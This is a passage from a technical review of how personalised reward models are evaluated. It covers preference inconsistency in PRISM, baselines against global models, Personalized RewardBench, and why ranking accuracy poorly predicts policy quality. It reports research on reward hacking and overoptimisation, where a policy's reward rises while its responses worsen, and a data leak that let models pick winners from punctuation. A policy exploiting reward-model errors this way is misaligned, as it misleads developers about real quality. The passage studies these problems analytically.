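| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

People repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones, as expected, but the sample is too small to establish the difference (15 ± 22 points). The overall agreement of 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so q could be anywhere from 69% to 88%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 75 comparisons come from only ten people.

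Another problem is that a change from A to the middle option, "about the same", counts as a mismatch, even though the person never preferred B. If half of the 24 mismatches were of this kind, people would have repeated their choice in 51 of the 63 cases where they picked a side both times. Agreement would then be 81%, and q would be 89%.

Ties can have a large effect on agreement figures. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that two annotators comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but contradicted each other on only 10%. Anyone reporting a retest should therefore count reversals and moves to a tie separately.

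The memory study dropped the "slightly better" judgements because of their low consistency and tested its own reward model on 291 "much better" pairs. The model scored 72.8%, which the study describes as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. That figure is the lowest value the ceiling could have for these pairs, and the formula puts the highest at 85%. The model therefore had between 1 and 12 points of room to improve, before allowing for ties and sampling error.

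Inconsistency is likely to be worse when both responses are good. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found high rates of inconsistency among qualified people who compared complex, high-quality responses. Some of their choices were intransitive, meaning that a person preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that gives each response a single score must get at least one of those three pairs wrong. PRISM's pairs can't contain such a cycle within one turn, because they come from ratings, which always form an order. The participants might still have made intransitive choices if they had compared the responses directly.

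### The repeated items in PRISM

Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once, although the study was not designed as a retest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that human feedback may not record genuine preferences, analyse 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One participant typed "Hello", received a friendly greeting, and rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated an accurate explanation of geocaching rules 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.

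These cases show that large swings occur, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 nearly identical items that already had a gap of at least 15 points, then kept only the exact repeats. To turn the 44 cases into a rate, we would need the total number of exact repeats, including those that the participant scored alike. The paper doesn't give that total, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate base rates from inconsistent cases alone.

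The closest figure to a rate of inconsistency comes from pairs of items that are similar but not always identical. Scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%). However, an appendix reports 43,933 pairs from PRISM at the same similarity threshold, and scores differed by that much in 54.9% of them. The larger set may include different responses to the same prompt, since PRISM's 8,011 opening turns, with up to six pairs each, would give up to about 48,000 pairs. People should score different responses differently, so a gap between those scores isn't evidence of inconsistency. The paper also states that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure may have the same problem, because it is much closer to the rate in the larger set.

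Researchers have to repeat the whole comparison to measure the ceiling, because even a reliable rate for single ratings would not give q. A participant who rates a response 80 one day and 60 the next may still prefer it both times to another response they rate 40.

### Is there a stable preference to learn?

The ceiling formula assumes that people have stable preferences but sometimes misreport them. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Converse concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway, a response now called a non-attitude. When a user has no preference between the two options in a pair, their choice is random and no model can expect to predict it with more than 50% accuracy.

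They also draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind, so the wording or format of a question can change the answer. In experiments from 1971, for example, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. On this view, a participant who rated a neutral answer about Kanye West 87 and later 54 may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive, without having a fixed opinion of it.

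Format has a similar effect on feedback about language models. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same responses. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in 58% of 500 human comparisons. This figure includes milder disagreements in which only one format produced a tie, such as when an annotator rated both responses 6 but picked one when choosing directly. Still, accuracy on pairs derived from ratings, like PRISM's, may not carry over to a test in which the same people choose directly.

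Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers working on personalisation should check whether a person has stable preferences before fitting a model to them. They sort the 44 PRISM cases into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 apparent mistakes in using the scale and 1 genuine but unsettled view, based on their own reading of each exchange. For instance, they call every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it.

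Inconsistency can be treated as noise that averages out. In Bradley–Terry terms, someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which can be detected with enough judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they argue that averaging fails when errors are mostly in one direction. Their evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of its annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so pooling everyone's ratings makes the prompts look less harmful. But they measure inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, and some of those prompts deserve different ratings.

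The reply works better for training than for testing. If five of a user's judgements all depend on one taste, such as a preference for short answers, and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model can therefore learn a simple taste from a few noisy choices, though it needs more if the person's choices depend on several things at once. But each test pair usually has only one recorded judgement. Random errors in those judgements lower the measured accuracy of every model that does better than chance, but on average they don't change the models' ranking.

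Systematic errors can change how models rank. If tired participants tend to pick the longer response, a model that favours length scores higher because it predicts the effect of their fatigue. Standard metrics may not reveal bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences, and reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in the usual metrics. Failing to notice a swap is weaker evidence of inconsistent judgement than choosing differently when asked again, since people may forget what they picked.

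Anyone collecting new judgements can measure how inconsistent they are by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise at least 20 items apart. They put the extra cost of repeating 5% at $250 on a $5,000 budget. They also advise 15 to 20 repeats per person, but at 68% agreement, 20 repeats give an interval of ±20 points, which is too wide to identify any but the most erratic annotators. Pooling 400 repeats from many people would narrow the interval to about ±5 points and place q between 76% and 84%.

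## Checking that accuracy reflects the individual user

Suppose 80% of a user's choices match what most other people chose on the same pairs. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will score 80% for this user without any information about them. A score of 82% may therefore show very little about the person, depending on which pairs the model gets right. Here are two ways to reach 82% on 100 test pairs:

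| Model | Correct on the 80 pairs where the user agrees with the majority | Correct on the 20 pairs where the user disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the majority | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80 |
| Model A | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 82 |
| Model B | 68 (85%) | 14 (70%) | 82 |

Only Model B has learned much about this user, because it predicts most of the choices that set the user apart. But accuracy on the 20 disagreements isn't enough by itself, since random guessing gets half of them right, which is more than Model A does.

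Adding the two percentages gives a fairer measure. A model with no information about the user can't predict when they will disagree with the majority. If it picks the majority's choice 90% of the time, it will be right on about 90% of the pairs where the user agrees with the majority and 10% of the pairs where they disagree, for a total of 100%. Random guessing also gives 100%. Model A's total is 125% and Model B's is 155%. In practice, a global model's total can exceed 100%, because it makes most of its mistakes about the majority's choice on close pairs, where the user is also more likely to disagree with the majority. Each model's total should therefore be compared with a global model's total on the same pairs.

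The tester should leave the user's own vote out of the majority. If five people choose at random, each agrees with the majority 69% of the time when their own vote counts towards it.

Inconsistency also causes some disagreements with the majority. A user who shares all of the majority's preferences but doesn't always choose according to them might agree with the majority only 80% of the time, even though they have no individual taste to learn.

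### Why a global model follows the majority

Suppose k of n users prefer response A to response B, and d is A's score minus B's. The Bradley–Terry loss for this pair, summed over the users, is

loss = −k log σ(d) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(d))

This is smallest when σ(d) = k/n, so the model's predicted probability equals the share of users who chose A. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves this and describes it as majority voting. If 70% of users always want the longer summary and 30% always want the shorter one, the model predicts a 70% chance that any given user will choose the longer one. That is 30 points too low for the majority and 70 points too high for the minority.

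The P-DPO paper tested users with opposite preferences by replacing the real choices of TL;DR annotators with a rule about length. Under this rule, seven of the ten annotators with the most judgements always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. A standard DPO model averaged 74.8% accuracy for the seven and 25.1% for the three, because it picked the longer summary about 75% of the time for both groups. P-DPO, a personalised version that learns an embedding for each user, averaged 89.3% and 94.4%. For annotators outside the training data, it had only a generic embedding and scored 55.3%, about the same as standard DPO (55.4%). The gain therefore came from information about individual users.

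### Four measurements on the same pairs

A tester needs a global reward model's accuracy as a baseline. The global model should be built on the same base model and trained on the same judgements as the personalised one, because otherwise higher accuracy from a better base model could look like personalisation.

A global model can also reveal faults in the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code saved each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the winner from the punctuation, and accuracy was about 98%. After they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. A global model can learn the same clue, so a near-perfect global score on data where people disagree is a warning sign. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%, so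 this fault may not fully explain the published figure.

Next, the tester scores each user's pairs with the personalised model fitted to another user, chosen at random, and compares its accuracy with that of the global model and the user's own model. If the gain over the global model comes from extra parameters or a longer prompt, the other user's model should show it too.

A model fitted to a user's own judgements can predict that user's preferences better than a model fitted to another user's judgements, and still do worse than the global model. Suppose the user's own model scores 60%, the other user's model 55% and the global model 63%. The method has learned something about the user, but fitting to a few noisy judgements reduces accuracy by more than that knowledge raises it, so a developer would do better to use the global model.

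The remaining measurement is accuracy on contested pairs, where users disagree. Almost every pair in PRISM has only one judge, so the tester can't find contested pairs by counting votes. One substitute is to select pairs for which the global model's predicted probability is close to 50%. Selecting the pairs that the global model gets wrong would be a mistake, because the global model would score zero by construction.

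When the information about a user is their past text, swapping in another person's history changes the subject matter as well as the preferences, as *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out. If a cook's history helps a model judge answers about cooking, replacing it with a programmer's history will lower accuracy even if the two people have the same tastes. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a stricter control, replacing a user's records with other people's records of similar content and relevance to the prompt, and compares this with random replacements and swaps of the whole profile. Even the matched replacements control only for differences the researchers measured, and the paper does not treat the result as a causal effect of the user's identity.

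*UXBench Pro* (2026) shows that even a wrong profile can change an evaluator's preferences. An evaluator with no user profile preferred responses written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing it the user's true profile reduced this to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 points. With a scrambled profile that no longer matched the user, the shift was 57% smaller, or about 3 points. Without the scrambled profile for comparison, all 7.7 points would have seemed to come from knowing the user.

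### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues used the global, other-user and own-fit comparisons in a November 2026 study. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares, w̄, and a personal part, δ_u:

r(x, y; z_u) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is a frozen reward model's embedding of the prompt and response, and the columns of V are the base reward directions. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a global reward model, so the change in accuracy shows how much the user-specific terms contribute.

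They first checked the method on 60 simulated users with known preferences. All 60 judged pairs from the same pool of 1,200 responses, so a global model could not score well by recognising responses written to suit each user. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, the global model scored 52%, a model fitted to another user scored 58%, and a model fitted to the user being tested scored 91%. Over four runs, the user's own model beat the other user's by an average of 40 percentage points.

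This advantage was about zero on real choices from PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset from 15,000 participants in five countries. RBD scored 3 points higher than the pretrained reward model on a sample of 200 Community Alignment users. Removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement came from learning what the users had in common.

The result on Community Alignment is hard to explain by a lack of data per user, since the median user had 225 pairs and even users with at least 250 did not benefit. Removing the penalty that keeps the personal parts small didn't help either. For new users, the shared part alone scored 66.6%, and fitting a personal part lowered this to 65.4% with 5 adaptation pairs and 66.1% with 50.

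A method can also find no individual preferences because it can't detect them. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's embeddings. They picked one direction, removed any existing preference along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per user, the accuracy of the model fitted to each user's own pairs rose from 54% to 88%, while the global model stayed at 57%.

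RBD can therefore find a strong preference in as little data as PRISM provides. But the planted signal was half as large as the median difference between two responses' embeddings, and a single direction described every user's taste. Real preferences may be weaker, or the frozen embeddings may not represent them well. So Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD could recover, and do not conclude that the participants had no individual preferences.

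High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the method has learned the individual user's preferences. The simulated users' true reward directions are known, so the researchers could check whether each fitted direction was closest to the true direction of the user it was fitted to. In runs that varied how different the users were, RBD matched only about half of the users correctly. This was well above chance and better than LoRe, but far below what an accuracy of 91% might suggest.

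The two results are compatible because people with similar tastes make similar choices. If Ana and Ben both like formal answers but only Ana likes long ones, a model can confuse them and still predict most of their choices. The mistake matters more if a system uses the reward to generate long answers for Ben.

### How the gain depends on the dataset

Comparisons with a global model give very different results on different data:

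| Test data | Global model | Best personalised method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues | 73.7% | 87.0% (PAL) | +13.3 points |
| TL;DR, new users in *LoRe* | 64.3% | 66.7% (LoRe) | +2.4 points |
| PRISM, full test set, Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 62.7% (PReF) | −1.8 points |
| Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues | 85.0% | 85.0% (LoRe-Alt) | 0.0 points |

LoRe also beat the global model easily in Rezk and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, with 82.6% accuracy. The users in this experiment were probably designed to differ. Rezk and colleagues don't mention simulated choices, but their ten training users have 20,970 judgements in total. That is almost exactly 90% of the 23,299 in Li and colleagues' P-DPO experiment, where each user follows a rule about length. If the data is the same, a method only needs to learn whether a new user wants long or short summaries, which takes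 only a few adaptation pairs.

*LoRe* used the real choices of TL;DR annotators and found smaller gains. When each training user supplied 100 judgements, LoRe beat the global model by 6.2 points on new users. With 150 judgements each, its lead fell to 2.4 points because the global model improved more. Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation may therefore disappear when the global model has enough data.

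The global model's lead on PRISM is too uncertain to show that personalisation does harm. The 139 new users made only about 2,000 judgements in total, including the adaptation pairs, so each score has a margin of error of at least 2 points. However, PReF's 62.7% is the best of seven personalised results, chosen after the test, so it slightly overstates how well personalisation would do in a fresh comparison.

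### Measuring the room for personalisation

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much users disagree before comparing methods. They studied two simulated datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, and the choices of the five most active TL;DR annotators. P-SOUPS has users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
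|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The share of pairs with any disagreement rises with the number of users, so it is a poor way to compare datasets with different numbers of users. Each user's rate of agreement with the majority is more useful because it is the accuracy a model would get for that user by always predicting the majority choice. In P-SOUPS, opposing preferences nearly cancel out, so such a model would do little better than guessing.

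Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a global model's accuracy and the users' consistency. Simulated users are perfectly consistent. For TL;DR, where they had no repeated judgements, they suggest that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9. They base this on a reliability coefficient for surveys, which isn't the same as how often people repeat their choices. If the ceiling were 90%, a model that always predicted the majority choice would leave only 3 to 9 points of room on TL;DR. The true room could be larger, because they appear to count each user's own vote in the majority.

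They then compared eight methods. On TL;DR, all performed similarly except retrieval, which puts a user's most relevant past choices in the prompt. Retrieval did little better than guessing on every dataset. Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, where users disagree most, and the methods differed by up to 36%. A reward model with user embeddings, based on Li and colleagues' approach, performed best overall and beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. Those separate models are already personalised, so the 6% is the benefit of also learning from other people's judgements, not the gain over a global model.

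An average can also hide poor results for unusual users. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate reward model captured this user's preferences, but the global model did not, and the method with the best average accuracy only partly succeeded.

Personalisation can also damage abilities that a test on the user's own pairs doesn't cover. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour safe and well-reasoned responses, then fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, it became better at predicting those choices, but its safety and reasoning performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, there was little change in either direction. The experiment measured how the reward model ranked existing responses, so it doesn't show how much less safe an assistant trained with that model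 would be. A tester can check for the same damage by running a general benchmark before and after personalisation.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* builds pairs that are meant to differ only in how well they suit the user. Its 2,830 pairs, one per user, cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each user's past questions and a rubric listing what that user needs from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions to meet the rubric in the chosen response and avoid it in the rejected one.

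Human annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. The chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the user's rubric, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The rejected responses also scored somewhat lower on general quality:

| Quality | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
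| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

The highest accuracy in the main test was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. The off-the-shelf models had no access to the user's profile in this test, so 75.9% is a strong baseline for a model with no information about the individual. *Personalized RewardBench* instead presents it as evidence that current reward models struggle with personalisation.

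The paper attributes the high baseline to overlap between users' rubrics and general standards. In one example, the rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The chosen response recommends a constructive conversation, while the rejected one focuses on technical matters. Most people would probably prefer the chosen response, whatever they know about the user. Another likely reason is that the chosen and rejected responses differ in general quality. An answer that deliberately leaves out what someone needs will often be less helpful, and an ordinary reward model can detect that.

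Given the true rubric, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.8% to 99.1%. This oracle result shows that the labels fit the rubrics and that a model can apply them. It does not show that a user's choices are 98% predictable, because the users never chose between these responses. The test was also easy in some ways, because Gemini 3 Flash had written the responses from the same rubrics, and the chosen responses shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the rubrics as the rejected ones.

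The developers also tested whether writing style alone could identify the correct response. They trained simple classifiers on either the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", or features such as length and punctuation. The classifiers scored 61% to 65%. The developers treat this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but these scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing, and several reward models scored in the same range. The figures may also understate how well style predicts the correct response. If the classifiers labelled one response at a time, 65% would correspond to roughly 71% when choosing between two responses, assuming normally distributed and independent scores.

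In another check, a language model paraphrased every response while keeping its meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models don't seem to rely on exact wording. But paraphrasing preserves differences in content and helpfulness, so they could still be relying on general quality. One Skywork model with 8 billion parameters also has an accuracy of 62.0% before paraphrasing in this test, but averages 68.5% in the main results. This difference is unexplained and about three times as large as the biggest change from paraphrasing.

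The results with user profiles are better evidence about personalisation. Adding the raw profile to the prompt made off-the-shelf reward models less accurate. The developers then trained a planner, a model that predicts the rubric from the question and the user's past questions. Giving reward models the predicted rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the baseline. But a planner can guess many of the needs from the question alone, without learning anything about the user. Running the planner with another person's past questions would show how much of the gain depends on the right profile.

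## Why a model that ranks well can still guide generation badly

A personalised reward model can pass all of these checks and still lead to poor responses, because the test only checks which of two finished responses the model scores higher. Generation can also depend on the highest score among many responses, the size of the scores and the scores of unfinished text.

Most of the evidence comes from global reward models. To avoid the cost of human judgements, researchers usually steer a policy with some reward models and score its responses with another, strong one, called the "gold" model. These experiments show how a reward model's errors affect a policy, but the gold model represents a single set of preferences, and its judgements are consistent unless the researchers add noise.

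### How well accuracy predicts results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models after reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 pairings, they measured policy regret, the improvement a developer loses by optimising a policy for the substitute instead of the gold model. More accurate substitutes tended to give better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for Best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (1 would mean the more accurate model always did better). But substitutes with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

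In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine public reward models to label training data, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy on human choices predicted the votes better than any other measure they tried, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 when they counted only the kinds of prompt where it did worst. Scores on RewardBench, the most popular benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. Four of the nine trained copies scored no higher than the original model.

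Newer results are less favourable to accuracy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models by reinforcement learning with 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the improvement in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The choice of reward models may explain part of the difference from Wen and colleagues' results. Wen and colleagues used ten models that differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from, so a model that did worse on the test pairs was probably worse everywhere. Public reward models also differ in size, training data and the spread of their scores.

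*Personalized RewardBench* uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. Several mechanisms contribute to this gap, and they don't all affect the same generation methods.

### Test pairs written by other models

Whichever way developers use a reward model to guide generation, they apply it to text from their own policy, where it may be more or less accurate than on the test pairs.

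In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracies. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Variance of scores on the policy's responses |
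|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold model with squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Someone choosing among the first five models by accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one that was worst at ranking the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly in reinforcement learning and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's reward rises while its responses get worse.

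Testing on the policy's own responses doesn't always help, though. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the policy they were optimising, the correlation between accuracy and results fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for Best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The two findings are compatible if the source of the test pairs matters mainly when reward models have learned from different kinds of text. Personalised reward models often have learned from different text, since one developer may start from a strong public reward model and another from a small language model.

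### Errors at the top of the ranking

Accuracy gives every pair equal weight, but Best-of-N returns only the response with the highest score. Suppose a user would rank ten responses from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The ten responses form 45 pairs. Two reward models rank them as follows:

- Model A: 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9
- Model B: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 9, 8, 6, 7

Model A ranks the worst of ten responses first and orders the other nine correctly, so it gets the nine pairs that include the worst response wrong. Model B also gets nine pairs wrong, all among the five worst responses. Both models order 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but when choosing from all ten responses, Model A selects the worst and Model B selects the best.

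The difference grows with the number of candidates. If the system draws N of the ten responses at random, the reward models select the best one available this often:

| Candidates (N) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

Best-of-N with two candidates is the same task as the accuracy test. With more candidates, a single overrated response can make the results much worse, because Best-of-N selects it every time it appears.

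On PRISM's opening turns, a tester can also report how often a reward model gives its highest score to the response the user rated highest. Wen and colleagues found that using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and results, from 0.64 to 0.66 for Best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

Wen and colleagues also found that the most informative test pairs depend on the generation method. For Best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen response came from the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the best pairs compared top-ranked responses with middle-ranked ones. They attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that the reward model more often compares good responses with each other.

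Reinforcement learning also gives errors unequal weight because of how it updates the policy. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push on a response y at each moment is

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect. An error among responses that score below the average usually has little effect too, because training pushes all of them down.

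Some of a reward model's errors even help training. Suppose the best response has a true score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy produces the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%. The average score is then −0.62, and training pushes the mediocre response up nearly 18 times as strongly as the best one, so the policy can settle on the mediocre response for a long time. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 led the policy straight to the best one, although the accuracy test would count that score against the reward model.

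They then devised a version of accuracy that ignores errors in which the rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

### The size of score differences

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by five changes neither its accuracy nor the response that Best-of-N selects. It can change every token in reward-guided decoding, which picks the token with the highest value of

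log π(token) + λ × reward

Suppose token A has a log-probability of −0.5 and a reward of 0.2, token B has a log-probability of −1.5 and a reward of 0.6, and λ is 1. The totals are −0.3 for A and −0.9 for B, so the system picks A. If all rewards are five times as large, the totals are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so it picks B.

A developer can undo a uniform change of scale by adjusting λ, but a personalised reward model may spread its scores more widely for some users than for others, even if it is equally accurate for all of them. If λ is the same for everyone, users whose scores lie close together will receive nearly the same text as they would without personalisation, while users whose scores are widely spread may receive text to which the policy would normally assign very low probability.

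In reinforcement learning, the scale of the rewards matters mainly when the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expect rescaling to make almost no difference without a penalty, because the usual training algorithm adjusts for the overall size of the loss. Razin and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that multiplying the rewards didn't change their results.

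What did matter in their experiments was how far apart the reward model placed the responses that the policy was likely to write, after they had put all the reward models on a common scale. They call this reward variance. If it is low, most of the policy's responses get nearly the same reward, so training has little to work with. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

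(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

The gold model with squeezed scores ranked every pair correctly, but training with it improved the policy much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the improvement in gold score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward variance and −0.54 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.83. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but unhelpful, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

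High variance doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in the gold score. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Accuracy measured without reference to the policy can't capture this difference.

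### Scores for unfinished text

Reward-guided decoding needs scores for partial responses. The useful score for a partial response is the average reward of the complete responses that could follow from it. A reward model trained on complete responses was not trained to estimate that average, and its accuracy on complete responses doesn't show whether it can.

Suppose a reward model has learned that a user likes short answers. At each decoding step, nearly every candidate token makes the text exactly one token longer, so the length so far doesn't distinguish between them. But "In short" and "There are seven things to consider" lead to responses of very different lengths. To steer the policy towards a short answer, the reward model would have to predict the length of the full response from its opening words.

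One remedy is to train a separate model to predict, from the beginning of a response, the reward the finished response will receive. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested this approach, called controlled decoding, with Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, the responses got worse as the weight on the predicted reward increased, even at small weights. With another, they barely improved, and doubling the training data to 20,000 examples didn't help. The paper concludes that the predictions were not a meaningful estimate of the final reward. Rezk and colleagues include another option among their baselines, a reward model trained to score each next token directly.

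Best-of-N and standard reinforcement learning avoid this problem because they score only complete responses.

### Responses the reward model overrates

A high score can mean that a response is good or that the reward model has overrated it. The harder a system searches for high scores, the more overrated responses it finds. A system searches harder when it uses more candidates in Best-of-N, a larger λ in decoding or longer training in reinforcement learning.

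Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on its choices. As they optimised harder, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the reward model's own score kept rising. They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every response the same probability as the original and grows as the two move apart. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

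Best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. For Best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Since the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, a reward model that gives its best results with 16 candidates would do no better than no selection at all with about 4,200. Best-of-N with a modest N therefore carries less risk than reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further.

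DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Accuracy gives some idea of how much of a promised gain is real. Suppose each score is the response's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. From Wen and colleagues' equations for this case, the share of the promised gain that is real works out as

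share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

where accuracy means agreement with the user's true preferences, without the noise in recorded choices. The share is 21% at 65% accuracy and 65% at 80%. The other 79% or 35% comes from selecting responses with lucky errors.

Under these assumptions, though, stronger optimisation never makes the responses worse, only less good than their scores suggest. The declines that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as occasional very large errors, which accuracy doesn't reveal. Wen and colleagues found that, among reward models of similar accuracy, strong optimisation hardly lowered the gold score in some pairings but lowered it noticeably in others.

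Two papers from 2026 found that models that perform similarly by one measure can have very different effects when used to train a policy. *R-Align* trained the same policy with each of two generative judges that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's performance collapsed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models gave similar results with Best-of-N, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO. Good results from using a reward model in one way are therefore weak evidence that it will work well in another. Rising reward doesn't show that responses are getting better either, so a win rate is circular if the reward model that guided the responses also judges them.

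Personalised reward models may be especially vulnerable because they have so little data about each person. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the achievable gain. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best possible gain grows roughly as

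√min(log M, K)

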